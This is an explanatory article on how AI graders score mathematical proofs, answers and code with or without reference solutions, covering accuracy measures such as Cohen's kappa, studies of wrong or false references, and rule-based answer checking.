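# Grading AI reasoning with reference answers: how AI graders score mathematics and code, and what human reviewers add

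## How grading with a reference works and how its accuracy is measured

Language models now write more mathematical proofs, exam answers and computer programs than any team of experts could mark by hand, and other language models do much of the marking. An AI grader is a language model that researchers have prompted or trained to judge such work; many papers call it a judge or a verifier. It may receive only the problem and the response, or also a reference, which is an answer, solution, program or set of tests that people already trust. Researchers have given AI graders references since 2023, reasoning that it is easier to compare a response with a correct solution than to judge it without one. They use the grades to rank models on benchmarks, pick one response out of many and reward models during training, so a grader's mistakes affect published rankings and the behaviour of later models.

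*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) defines the grader as a function that takes a problem, a response and optional context, and returns a whole number from 0 to 7, the scale used at major mathematics olympiads. The context can include a reference solution, a marking scheme (a problem-specific list of what earns and loses points, often called a rubric), or both. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader with both "Full" and a grader with neither "Blind". Blind grading is the same as reference-free grading.

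### One problem, graded in three ways

In an invented example, the problem is to find, with proof, the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every integer n. The reference answer is 6. The reference solution factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. One of them is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so 6 always divides the product. No larger integer works, because n = 2 gives exactly 6. The response being graded answers 6 because that is the greatest common divisor of 6, 24 and 60, the values for n = 2, 3 and 4.

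A grader that has only the reference answer gives the one-word verdict "correct" because the solution's answer, 6, matches the reference, while one that has to judge the proof returns "incorrect" because three examples do not cover every integer.

A score measures how far the response got. Suppose the marking scheme gives 2 points for showing that nothing above 6 works, 2 for the factorisation, and 3 for deducing divisibility by 2 and by 3. The response earns the first 2 points, since any integer that divides every value must divide the value at n = 2. It earns nothing else, so it scores 2 out of 7.

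A critique is a written explanation of what is wrong with the response. Here it might read: "The case n = 2 rules out every integer above 6. The response does not show that 6 divides n³ − n for n greater than 4. Factoring the expression would prove this." A critique can be given with or without a score.

Both verdicts on this response are defensible, so whoever runs the grading must decide beforehand which question the grader should answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same point about training in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers. If the aim is to reward valid reasoning, they argue, then accepting a right answer that rests on flawed steps is an error. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a real case, a problem that asks for every function with certain properties. OpenAI's model o3 tried only straight-line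 functions, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but the argument would earn little or no credit at an olympiad.

A reference also shows only one way to solve a problem. Another response to the invented problem might check the six possible remainders of n after division by 6, find that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 each time, and then point to n = 2. This proof is complete but uses no factorisation, so a grader that followed the marking scheme line by line would withhold 2 points. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) guards against this by instructing the grader to treat the scheme "as advisory guidance, not a script".

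### What serves as a reference

The shortest reference is a final answer. Luong and colleagues built a grader for this case by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their prompt, they tell the model to copy out the reference answer, extract the final answer from the response, try to prove that the two are equal before concluding that they differ, and return a verdict with no partial credit. The grader ignores the response's reasoning, but it still needs some mathematics to recognize equal answers that are written differently, such as "all real numbers except −4" and (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞).

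For a proof, the reference is a worked solution that shows the grader one correct way to complete it, usually with a marking scheme that sets how many points each part is worth. The scheme that Ma and colleagues print for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for an argument by the pigeonhole principle, 2 for finding two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving a lemma about them. A response that stops after the pigeonhole step can get at most 3 points, and one that merely names theorems gets 0. In the prompt that Luong and colleagues use for proofs, the grader must assume that the reference solution is correct, so an error in the reference can lead to wrong grades.

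Code allows two more kinds of reference. A reference program is a trusted solution that the grader can read next to the response. A set of tests pairs inputs with the outputs they should produce, and a computer runs the response on each input and compares the results, without needing a language model. Tests check a program only on the inputs that someone thought to include, so a wrong program can pass them all. Formal proofs can also be checked mechanically. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step without a reference solution. But as Gupta and Joshi note, Lean certifies only the formal statement, which a person or a model may have translated wrongly from the original problem.

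Large evaluations mix these methods. MathArena, a public platform that compares models on mathematics, lists twelve recent benchmarks in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Six of them compare final answers. Official contest juries graded two proof competitions, the platform's own experts graded a third, and a panel of AI graders graded a fourth, with human review of every solution. An AI grader marks another benchmark, and Lean checks the last.

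### What people do with the grades

The most visible use of graders is in scoring benchmarks. The grader marks each of a model's responses, and the average mark becomes the model's published score.

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses to the same problem and a grader selects the one it rates highest. The grader has to rank the responses, and a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish an adequate proof from an excellent one if both pass. Ma and colleagues had experts score 16 responses to each of 29 problems, let various graders choose among them, and compared the experts' scores for the chosen proofs. Graders that gave scores from 0 to 7 chose much better proofs than graders that gave verdicts.

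Grades also serve as training data for other models. The simplest method is to train a new model to imitate the highly scored responses. Ospanov and colleagues instead produce material for training graders. They give a model a reference solution and a target score, and the model inserts errors that should lower the score to exactly that target. It then criticises and revises its work until the errors fit the grading scheme. This produces a flawed proof with a score and a justification. Training on such proofs brought graders into closer agreement with the experts.

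The fourth use is as a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, trains a model using an automatic check against a reference. The model gets a fixed reward if its response is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. An older approach first trains a second model on human preferences and uses its scores as the reward. In the common version of the newer method that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model writes a group of responses to one problem, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If two of eight responses pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the passing responses more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all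 eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. Because the algorithm uses only the checker's output, it reinforces a wrong response that passed exactly as much as a right one.

### Measuring verdicts

Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy by treating human experts' judgements as correct and counting how often the grader disagrees with them. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts.

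The rate at which a grader agrees with humans is misleading whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose humans judge 30 of 100 proofs correct. A grader that fails every proof without reading it agrees with them on 70. Another grader, which accepts 27 of the 30 correct proofs and 10 of the 70 wrong ones, agrees with them on 87.

| | Fails everything | Accepts 37 proofs |
|---|---|---|
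| Correct proofs accepted | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 |
| Agreement with humans | 70% | 87% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.73 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.71 |

On agreement alone, a grader that does no work at all trails a useful one by only 17 points. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

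κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useful grader accepts 37% of the proofs and the humans accept 30%. If both accepted proofs at random at these rates, they would accept the same proof 0.37 × 0.30 = 11.1% of the time and reject the same proof 0.63 × 0.70 = 44.1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 55.2%. They actually agree on 87% of the proofs, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.71. The grader that fails every proof agrees with the humans 70% of the time, which is the same as its chance agreement, so its kappa is zero.

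Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found almost the same numbers on 200 real olympiad proofs. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the human graders 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them 87.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.716.

Raising a grader's precision tends to lower its recall, and kappa does not show which of the two is lower. If three graders vote on a proof, requiring all three votes to pass it tends to give higher precision and lower recall than requiring a simple majority. The better setting depends on how the grades will be used. Someone collecting proofs for a training set, for example, can accept losing good ones and will want precision.

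Precision also depends on the share of correct proofs in the batch, which people easily forget when they apply a figure from one study to another. The useful grader wrongly accepts one in seven wrong proofs. If its error rates stayed the same on a harder set in which only 10 of 100 proofs are correct, it would accept 9 correct proofs and about 13 wrong ones, and its precision would drop from 0.73 to about 0.41.

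### Measuring scores

Scores need other measures, because a 6 where the expert gave 7 is a smaller mistake than a 6 where the expert gave 0. Suppose the experts score four proofs 7, 1, 0 and 6, and the grader gives 6, 3, 1 and 6. The differences are −1, +2, +1 and 0. The mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, which is 1 point. Bias is the average with the signs included, which is +0.5, so this grader is a little generous. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference. It is 1.22, higher than the mean absolute error because squaring gives the 2-point miss extra weight. The fourth measure is the share of scores within one point of the expert's, which is three out of four. Ma and colleagues report all four measures.

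Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau compares only the order of the scores. It is the number of pairs of items that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). A constant shift in scores changes neither measure, so a grader that adds 2 points to every expert score correlates perfectly with the experts but has a mean absolute error of 2. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 36 of 54 AI graders correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better, but only 27 also passed a test of human-like agreement based on kappa.

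For scales with several steps, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in education but add that it is not a universal rule. The agreement they report between their own human annotators depends heavily on the measure. Two experts marking the same proofs gave identical scores 58% of the time and scores within one point of each other 85% of the time. For those same marks, the weighted kappa was 0.76 and Pearson's correlation was 0.89.

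### Why good averages can hide bad marks

Many published claims about AI graders rest on the correlation between the average scores that the grader and humans give several models on a whole benchmark. These averages can correlate closely even when the grader misgrades many individual responses.

A grader that is often wrong about single proofs can still measure models' average scores accurately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the grader's errors on single proofs follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. About six marks in ten will then differ from the expert's score by more than a point. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when averaged over 30 problems, and the standard deviation of the error in a model's average falls to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points,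 the expected correlation between the grader's averages and the experts' is about 0.97.

When Luong and colleagues averaged each of 14 models' scores over 30 problems, their proof grader's results correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. When they asked models to sort single proofs into four categories, the best model chose the right category 54% of the time. They note that the two results are not directly comparable, because the models grading single proofs had no reference solution or guidelines. Averaging explains part of the gap and the missing context explains another part, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. They also report that the proof grader tends to score too high, a fault that would have little effect on a correlation of averages.

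The invented correlation of 0.97 depended on the models differing widely in quality. If the same grader scores only leading models, whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the expected correlation falls to about 0.48. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on AI graders of search results, objects to correlation as evidence because adding systems of widely varying quality can raise it even if the grader struggles to separate the best ones, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

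It also needed errors that cancel out. A grader that favours a certain style, or one company's models, keeps making the same mistake, and averaging doesn't remove it. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with chatbots and human preferences, where there is no reference and no right answer. Five AI graders each judged 4,000 pairs of responses from nine chatbots. Two of the graders agreed only weakly with the human votes on single pairs, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, but still ranked the nine chatbots almost as the humans did (tau 0.889, or 2 of 36 pairs ordered differently). Two others reached a tau of 0.667. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reached 0.167, and it favoured Anthropic's chatbots far more than the voters did. Part of the weak agreement comes from the human votes, since only one user voted on each pair. Han and Kim had predicted that the median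 tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.667.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a starker case from work on conversational systems, in which the ranking of systems matched the human ranking perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.61 down to 0.12. It recommends also measuring agreement label by label, which seems right for any grader whose single grades have consequences. Best-of-n selection, for example, keeps only one response per problem, so one inflated score can make it keep the wrong one.

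## What a reference adds, and what happens when it is wrong

Giving AI graders references goes back to MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They found that AI graders marked mathematics, reasoning and code poorly, and that a grader failed less often on mathematics when its prompt included a reference. GPT-4 wrote these references, and nobody filtered out the bad ones.

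In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references for the benchmark's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions by hand and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). In its reference answer, GPT-4 used a suitable formula but dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a grader that relies on this reference will fail every correct response.

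### The argument for human-written references

Krumdick and colleagues compare an AI grader to a student who cannot answer an exam question and then has to mark other people's answers without the key. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. To judge whether a response is correct, a grader must know the answer or be able to work it out.
2. On hard questions, the grader can do neither.
3. A correct reference supplies the answer, and the grader uses it.

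If all three hold, graders need correct references on hard questions. Since the models cannot reliably write those themselves, people have to.

To test this, the researchers collected 1,200 responses by giving 200 questions to six models. Forty were the MT-Bench questions, with corrected references. Experts in business and finance wrote the other 160 and their reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. Three analysts marked each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and a single mistake anywhere made a response incorrect. All three agreed on 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 13% that had no majority or a majority for "not sure", which left 1,036.

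Five of the models then graded these responses with no reference, with a reference the grader had written itself, and with the human-written reference. The analysts had already marked each grader's own answers to the same questions, so the researchers could calculate Cohen's kappa separately for the questions a grader had answered correctly and the ones it had got wrong.

| AI grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
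|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

On the questions that GPT-4o had missed, its kappa was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with its own and 0.67 with the human one. The margins of error are about 0.12 either way, so the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 is well outside them. With a human reference, every grader did at least about as well on the questions it had missed as on those it had answered correctly. The gain from a human reference was usually smaller on questions the grader could already answer, and for four of the five graders that smaller gain was not statistically significant.

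Most of this is not visible in the overall figures. Across all questions and without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48, higher than either of its two figures in the table. This can happen because a grader's overall agreement also rises when it passes more responses on easy questions than on hard ones.

The design favours the human references because the analysts, whose marks the grader had to match, marked the responses using the same references. If a reference were wrong, the grader and the analysts could agree on a wrong verdict, which would raise kappa. People checked each reference at least twice, so such errors probably account for little of the jump from 0.24 to 0.67, but the experiment cannot show how much.

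The results also suggest that a person need not write the reference, as long as a person has checked it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the researchers compared the human-written references with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed as correct. Kappa was 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.61 with the confirmed answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking a model's answer often takes less work than having an expert write one, and the checked answers seem to work nearly as well for grading.

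Krumdick and colleagues also claim that a weak grader with a good reference beats a strong grader with a reference written by a model. When graders marked one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references did reach a higher overall kappa (0.63) than GPT-4o with its own references (0.52). The order reversed when graders had to pick the better of two responses, one correct and one incorrect, with Qwen at 0.56 and GPT-4o at 0.64.

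### Does grading require solving?

For some problems, a grader doesn't need to know the answer in advance. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigated how much AI graders benefit from this difference. They gave 15 models 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and had every model grade responses from all 15. The graders saw no reference answers, but the researchers used the known final answers to score the graders' verdicts.

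The graders often solved the problem anyway and compared the response with their own solution. As the problems got harder, the graders' solutions were wrong more often, and they rejected more correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that graders rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter. On hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. This figure is an estimate, because another language model looked for the mistakes. It implies that most of the wrongful rejections had some other cause.

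A grader without a reference will often make one up. The premise describes these models' behavior fairly well, though it does not hold in general.

Zhou and colleagues also found that better solvers were better graders. They measured grading by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the grader's own success rate at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 0.65, so replacing a fairly good solver with the best one available barely improved the grading.

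The link looks weaker in *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven graders on 21 tasks. After taking account of whether each response was right, the researchers found only a weak correlation between answering a question and judging answers to it. Before that adjustment, the results fit the exam analogy. On one set of multiple-choice questions, for example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on the rest. But the graders were also lenient. Mistral Large 2, the most lenient, accepted a share of responses about 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Leniency lowers scores most on the questions a grader misses, because other models tend to miss them too and most of the responses are wrong. A lenient grader would therefore do worse on those questions even if it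 knew the answers.

This warning against comparing a grader's results on easy and hard questions is fair, but it weakens Krumdick and colleagues' main finding less. They also compared the three kinds of reference on the same questions, with the same mix of right and wrong responses, so a change in the mix cannot explain the jump from 0.24 to 0.67.

### References that the grader writes itself

Lin and colleagues propose that the grader answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. With this step, the correlation between how well models answer questions and how well they judge answers rose by 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues suggest this would help people choose a grader, because they could go by how well models solve problems, which is easier to find out than how well they grade.

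A higher correlation does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because the correlation also rises if the grader gets worse on the questions it cannot answer. This seems to be part of what happened in Krumdick and colleagues' test with pairs of responses. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on the questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on the ones it had missed. The other four graders' kappas moved in the same directions. Each fall is small enough to be chance, but it happened with all five graders, which suggests a real effect. The pattern was much less clear when the graders marked single responses, as in the table above.

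The five graders also accepted wrong responses more often when the responses were their own. The gap was especially large when they used a reference they had written themselves or no reference at all. A model that makes a mistake in its response is likely to repeat it in its reference, so the two will match.

An easy improvement is to have a model answer each question many times and use the most common answer as the reference. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions at the start, but 92% of the verdicts based on it were right. Most of the responses were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the wrong majority answer and the check rejected them. The 92% figure is weak evidence of how the method would treat a correct response. When the majority is wrong, the check rejects every correct response to that question,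 which would most affect the grading of a model that often outperforms the majority.

Krumdick and colleagues produced the same kind of error on purpose by editing the human references so that the reasoning looked much the same but the final answer was false. Again on questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the analysts was 0.21 with the edited references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. Graders given the edited references rejected many correct responses and accepted few wrong ones. A slightly wrong reference was more harmful than an unrelated one, presumably because the graders could tell that the unrelated one was useless.

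### How far grading gets without any reference

The premise that graders cannot answer hard questions is the one most likely to weaken as models improve. GPT-4o correctly answered 68% of the finance questions in Krumdick and colleagues' test. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, point out that more recent models have won gold medals in mathematics competitions and settled open problems. They studied what newer models can do with only the problem and a proof, because mathematicians exploring new questions have no reference solution or marking scheme.

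GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models judged olympiad proofs from three collections, all written by language models and graded by human experts. A proof counted as correct only if the experts had given it full marks. Each model judged the proofs with three different prompts. Averaged over the prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models also gave different verdicts more often when they judged the same proof three times.

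The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. With a prompt to check the proof strictly, step by step, graders rejected many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3% with this prompt, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, but the two groups rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate. The paper calls accepting a flawed proof a false negative, rather than a false positive, because it treats finding an error as the positive result. Naik and colleagues read through the cases where graders accepted flawed proofs and describe two ways graders go wrong. Some copy the flawed reasoning word for word and approve it. Others notice a missing argument, supply it themselves, and pass the proof as if its author had written it.

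One of their remedies uses that second habit by telling the grader to repair the proof and then mark it as incorrect if it needed any repair. Their final method calls the grader twelve times, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are positive. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the collections, where it scored higher than the two large models.

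These graders are given no reference when they judge a proof, but the researchers used references to build them. To find good prompts, the researchers needed to know where the errors were in 140 flawed proofs, so they gave GPT-5 Mini the correct proofs and marking schemes and had it mark the errors. They checked 15 of its annotations by hand. They then chose the final set of prompts by how well the resulting verdicts matched experts' grades on several hundred proofs. The grader therefore still relied on people's knowledge of the right answers, but they supplied it once, in advance, instead of separately for each problem. This is useful for anyone with thousands of new problems and no solutions. The study didn't test the same graders with references, so it doesn't show how much better they would have done with them.

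### Better models make errors that are harder to see

A grader's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the response. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the grader Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The same trend appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every grader.

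The kind of mistake seems to explain this. Weak models contradict themselves or get simple calculations wrong, and a grader can spot these errors without knowing the answer. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from an incomplete list of cases, so the solution reads well throughout.

This matters to anyone who uses a grader as a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model answers 30 of 100 problems correctly, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct responses and rejects 68% of the wrong ones. It lets through 27 correct responses and about 22 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct responses from 30% to 55%. Now suppose a strong model answers 70 correctly, and the grader still accepts 90% of the correct responses but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. It lets through 63 correct responses and about 25 wrong ones, so the share rises only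 from 70% to 72%. The filter barely helps in the second case, but its users would see it accept 88 responses and might conclude that the model is doing well.

Zhou and colleagues measured something similar on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems. Google's Gemma 2 9B trailed the larger Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered both models' responses, and by 2.5 points afterwards. When strong models wrote the responses, filtering with GPT-4o raised scores hardly more than filtering with a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither grader caught many of the errors.

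All this weakens the argument that graders need references less as they improve. Newer graders can solve more problems, but they also have to grade newer models, and the responses that most need checking come from models about as good as the grader. A reference should help here, since a wrong final answer won't match it however well the solution reads. But Gupta and Joshi consider it an open question whether graders with references also lose accuracy as models improve, because nearly all the evidence comes from graders without references.

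### When the reference contradicts the model

A reference also helps only if the grader uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. Thirteen models graded answers to short factual questions from four existing datasets.

Each question had its original answer and a false one, plus a one-sentence response to match each. Pairing either answer, as the reference, with either response gives four combinations. The grader should accept the response if it matches the reference in the prompt and reject it otherwise, even when the reference is false. For example, a question about the best goalkeeper has the original answer Gianluigi Buffon. If the reference names Jens Lehmann instead, a response that names Lehmann should pass and one that names Buffon should fail. In the "plausible" version of the test, GPT-5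 suggested a believable false answer like this one. In the "random" version, the false answer came from another question in the dataset and only had to be the same type of thing, such as a person's name.

With the original references, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 96% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy fell with the false references.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, random | GPT-4o, plausible | GPT-5, random | GPT-5, plausible |
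|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general questions) | 37.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| SciQ (science) | 48.7 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PopQA (mostly people) | 27.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA (facts that may change) | 32.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

On the science questions with random references, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the combinations are matches, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The most common failure was rejecting a response that matched the reference exactly.

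Two results suggest that the graders relied on what they had learned in training when it conflicted with the reference, rather than simply misunderstanding the task. When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that agreed with the grader's own mistaken answer, the fall almost disappeared. The fall was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly.

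More forceful instructions helped a little, cutting GPT-4o's fall in accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step first reduced the fall for plausible references but raised it to 66.2 points for random ones on the science questions. Its accuracy in that case was below 34%, worse than if it had rejected every response, so it must also have accepted many responses that contradicted the reference. Larger models were not reliably better, but a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason at length fell by 13.8 points on the same test, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Together with GPT-5's small losses, this suggests that the problem is shrinking in newer models.

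It is unclear how much of this carries over to mathematics and code, because Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, as they acknowledge. A model has usually learned who won a race or what a cell contains before it sees the question, but it has to work out the answer to a new mathematics problem. A wrong reference may override a worked-out answer more easily than a remembered one, or less easily, because the model has a derivation to weigh against a bare number in the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues used false references that included worked reasoning, and these misled the graders much of the time. In a minority of cases, a grader noticed that the reference was wrong and judged the response correctly.

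### Following a doubtful reference or flagging it

Krumdick and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about what graders are for, so the two teams score the same behaviour in opposite ways. When a grader follows a false reference, Krumdick's team counts an error because the verdict on the response is wrong, while Lee's team counts a success because the grader followed its instructions.

Lee and colleagues argue that the grader should follow the reference regardless of what it has learned, because facts change after a model's training ends, accepted answers can differ between regions, and some datasets use made-up facts on purpose. One can add that when a grader follows the reference, people can find the resulting errors, correct the reference, and grade again. If the grader overrides the reference whenever its own answer differs, nobody can tell from the score which standard it applied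 to which response.

However, references are wrong quite often. Besides the 15 of 40 in MT-Bench, Gupta and Joshi cite errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked mathematics solutions, and in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. Faulty tests cause similar trouble in coding benchmarks. Expert authorship doesn't guarantee correctness either. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these may not have been wrong answers in the key, but the figure is a problem for the argument for human references, because graders most need a correct reference on hard questions, where people find it hardest to write one.

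Wrong keys also limit how high a model can score. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 90%, because a grader that follows the key will mark the other 10% wrong. GPT-5 is a far better grader than GPT-4o by Lee and colleagues' measure, but because it follows the key so closely, it would not flag the key's errors.

A grader can give its verdict by the reference and separately report that the reference looks wrong. How useful these reports are depends on how well the grader solves the problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, and that the grader and the reference never make the same mistake. A grader that solves 80% of the questions, whether or not the reference is correct, will disagree with 240 references. These include all 50 wrong ones, but the other 190 are correct, so in about four disagreements out of five the grader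 is the one that is wrong. A grader that solves 98% will disagree with only 69 references, and most of those disagreements will come from the 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who checks these 69 questions will find every wrong reference.

Graders sometimes make the same mistakes that answer keys contain, so a check like this would miss some errors. It still seems better than having the grader follow or overrule the key without reporting the disagreement. The same progress that makes references less necessary for easy questions also makes AI graders more useful for checking references.

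### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems have no reference answer. Most require a proof, but some require an object that a computer can test directly, such as the factors of a large number or a counterexample to a conjecture. A grader doesn't need a reference for these.

Zhou and colleagues found that AI graders are more likely to reject a correct response when the problem is hard, and to accept a wrong one when a strong model wrote it. Both trends make AI graders less reliable on open problems, because an attempt at one is usually a strong model's work on a very hard problem. The experiments used problems with known answers so that the graders could be scored, so nobody knows how far the trends continue beyond such problems.

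Correct proofs are also likely to be rare among the attempts. Suppose 5 of 100 attempted proofs are correct, and a grader accepts 88% of correct proofs and rejects 88% of wrong ones. That is roughly the best average balanced accuracy Naik and colleagues measured on olympiad problems. The grader would accept about 4 correct proofs and 11 wrong ones. A mathematician would then have about 15 proofs to read instead of 100, which is useful, but acceptance alone would be weak evidence that a proof is correct.

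In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. OpenAI said that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and readers had to judge those without a reference answer.

Lean still certifies only the formal statement, and the translation into it can go wrong even for carefully prepared problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including formal statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. An auditor can compare the formal version of a known problem with a published statement and solution, but the only source for a new theorem is the manuscript, so a mathematician has to read both versions and decide whether they match.

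## Checking final answers against an answer key

Even with a correct answer key, a checker can reject a correct response because the model wrote the answer in a different form from the key. Researchers usually compare the answers with a program that follows fixed rules, which is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same result every time. Some now use a language model instead, or combine the two.

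### The steps of an answer check

The program must first find the final answer in the response. Researchers usually tell the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the program copies the contents. If the response has no box, the program may find nothing or pick up the wrong expression. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

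The program then normalises both answers, meaning it rewrites them in a standard form. For example, it might remove spaces and dollar signs, and replace different commands for the same symbol with a single one. Without this step, the program would treat `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` as different answers, although they print the same fraction in two sizes.

Finally, the program compares the two. The simplest test is whether they are now identical strings. If they aren't, the program can convert both to decimals and accept the response if the difference is within a set tolerance, so that 0.5 matches 1/2. For answers with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, it can use symbolic algebra to check whether their difference simplifies to zero.

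A tolerance can also let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. When the reference is 10,000, that allows a difference of 1, so 10,001 passes. On 1,287 answers that were off by one, the checker rejected every answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every answer when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate on these answers, 16%, does not show this split. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, which often have large whole numbers as answers.

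### Two hard cases

In the earlier example, the reference is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and the response says "all real numbers except −4". The answers are equal, because every real number other than −4 is either below it or above it. But the strings have almost nothing in common, and neither answer is a single number that could be calculated and compared. Symbolic algebra could show that the two sets are equal, but only after the English phrase was translated into set notation. A language model can do the translation and the comparison together.

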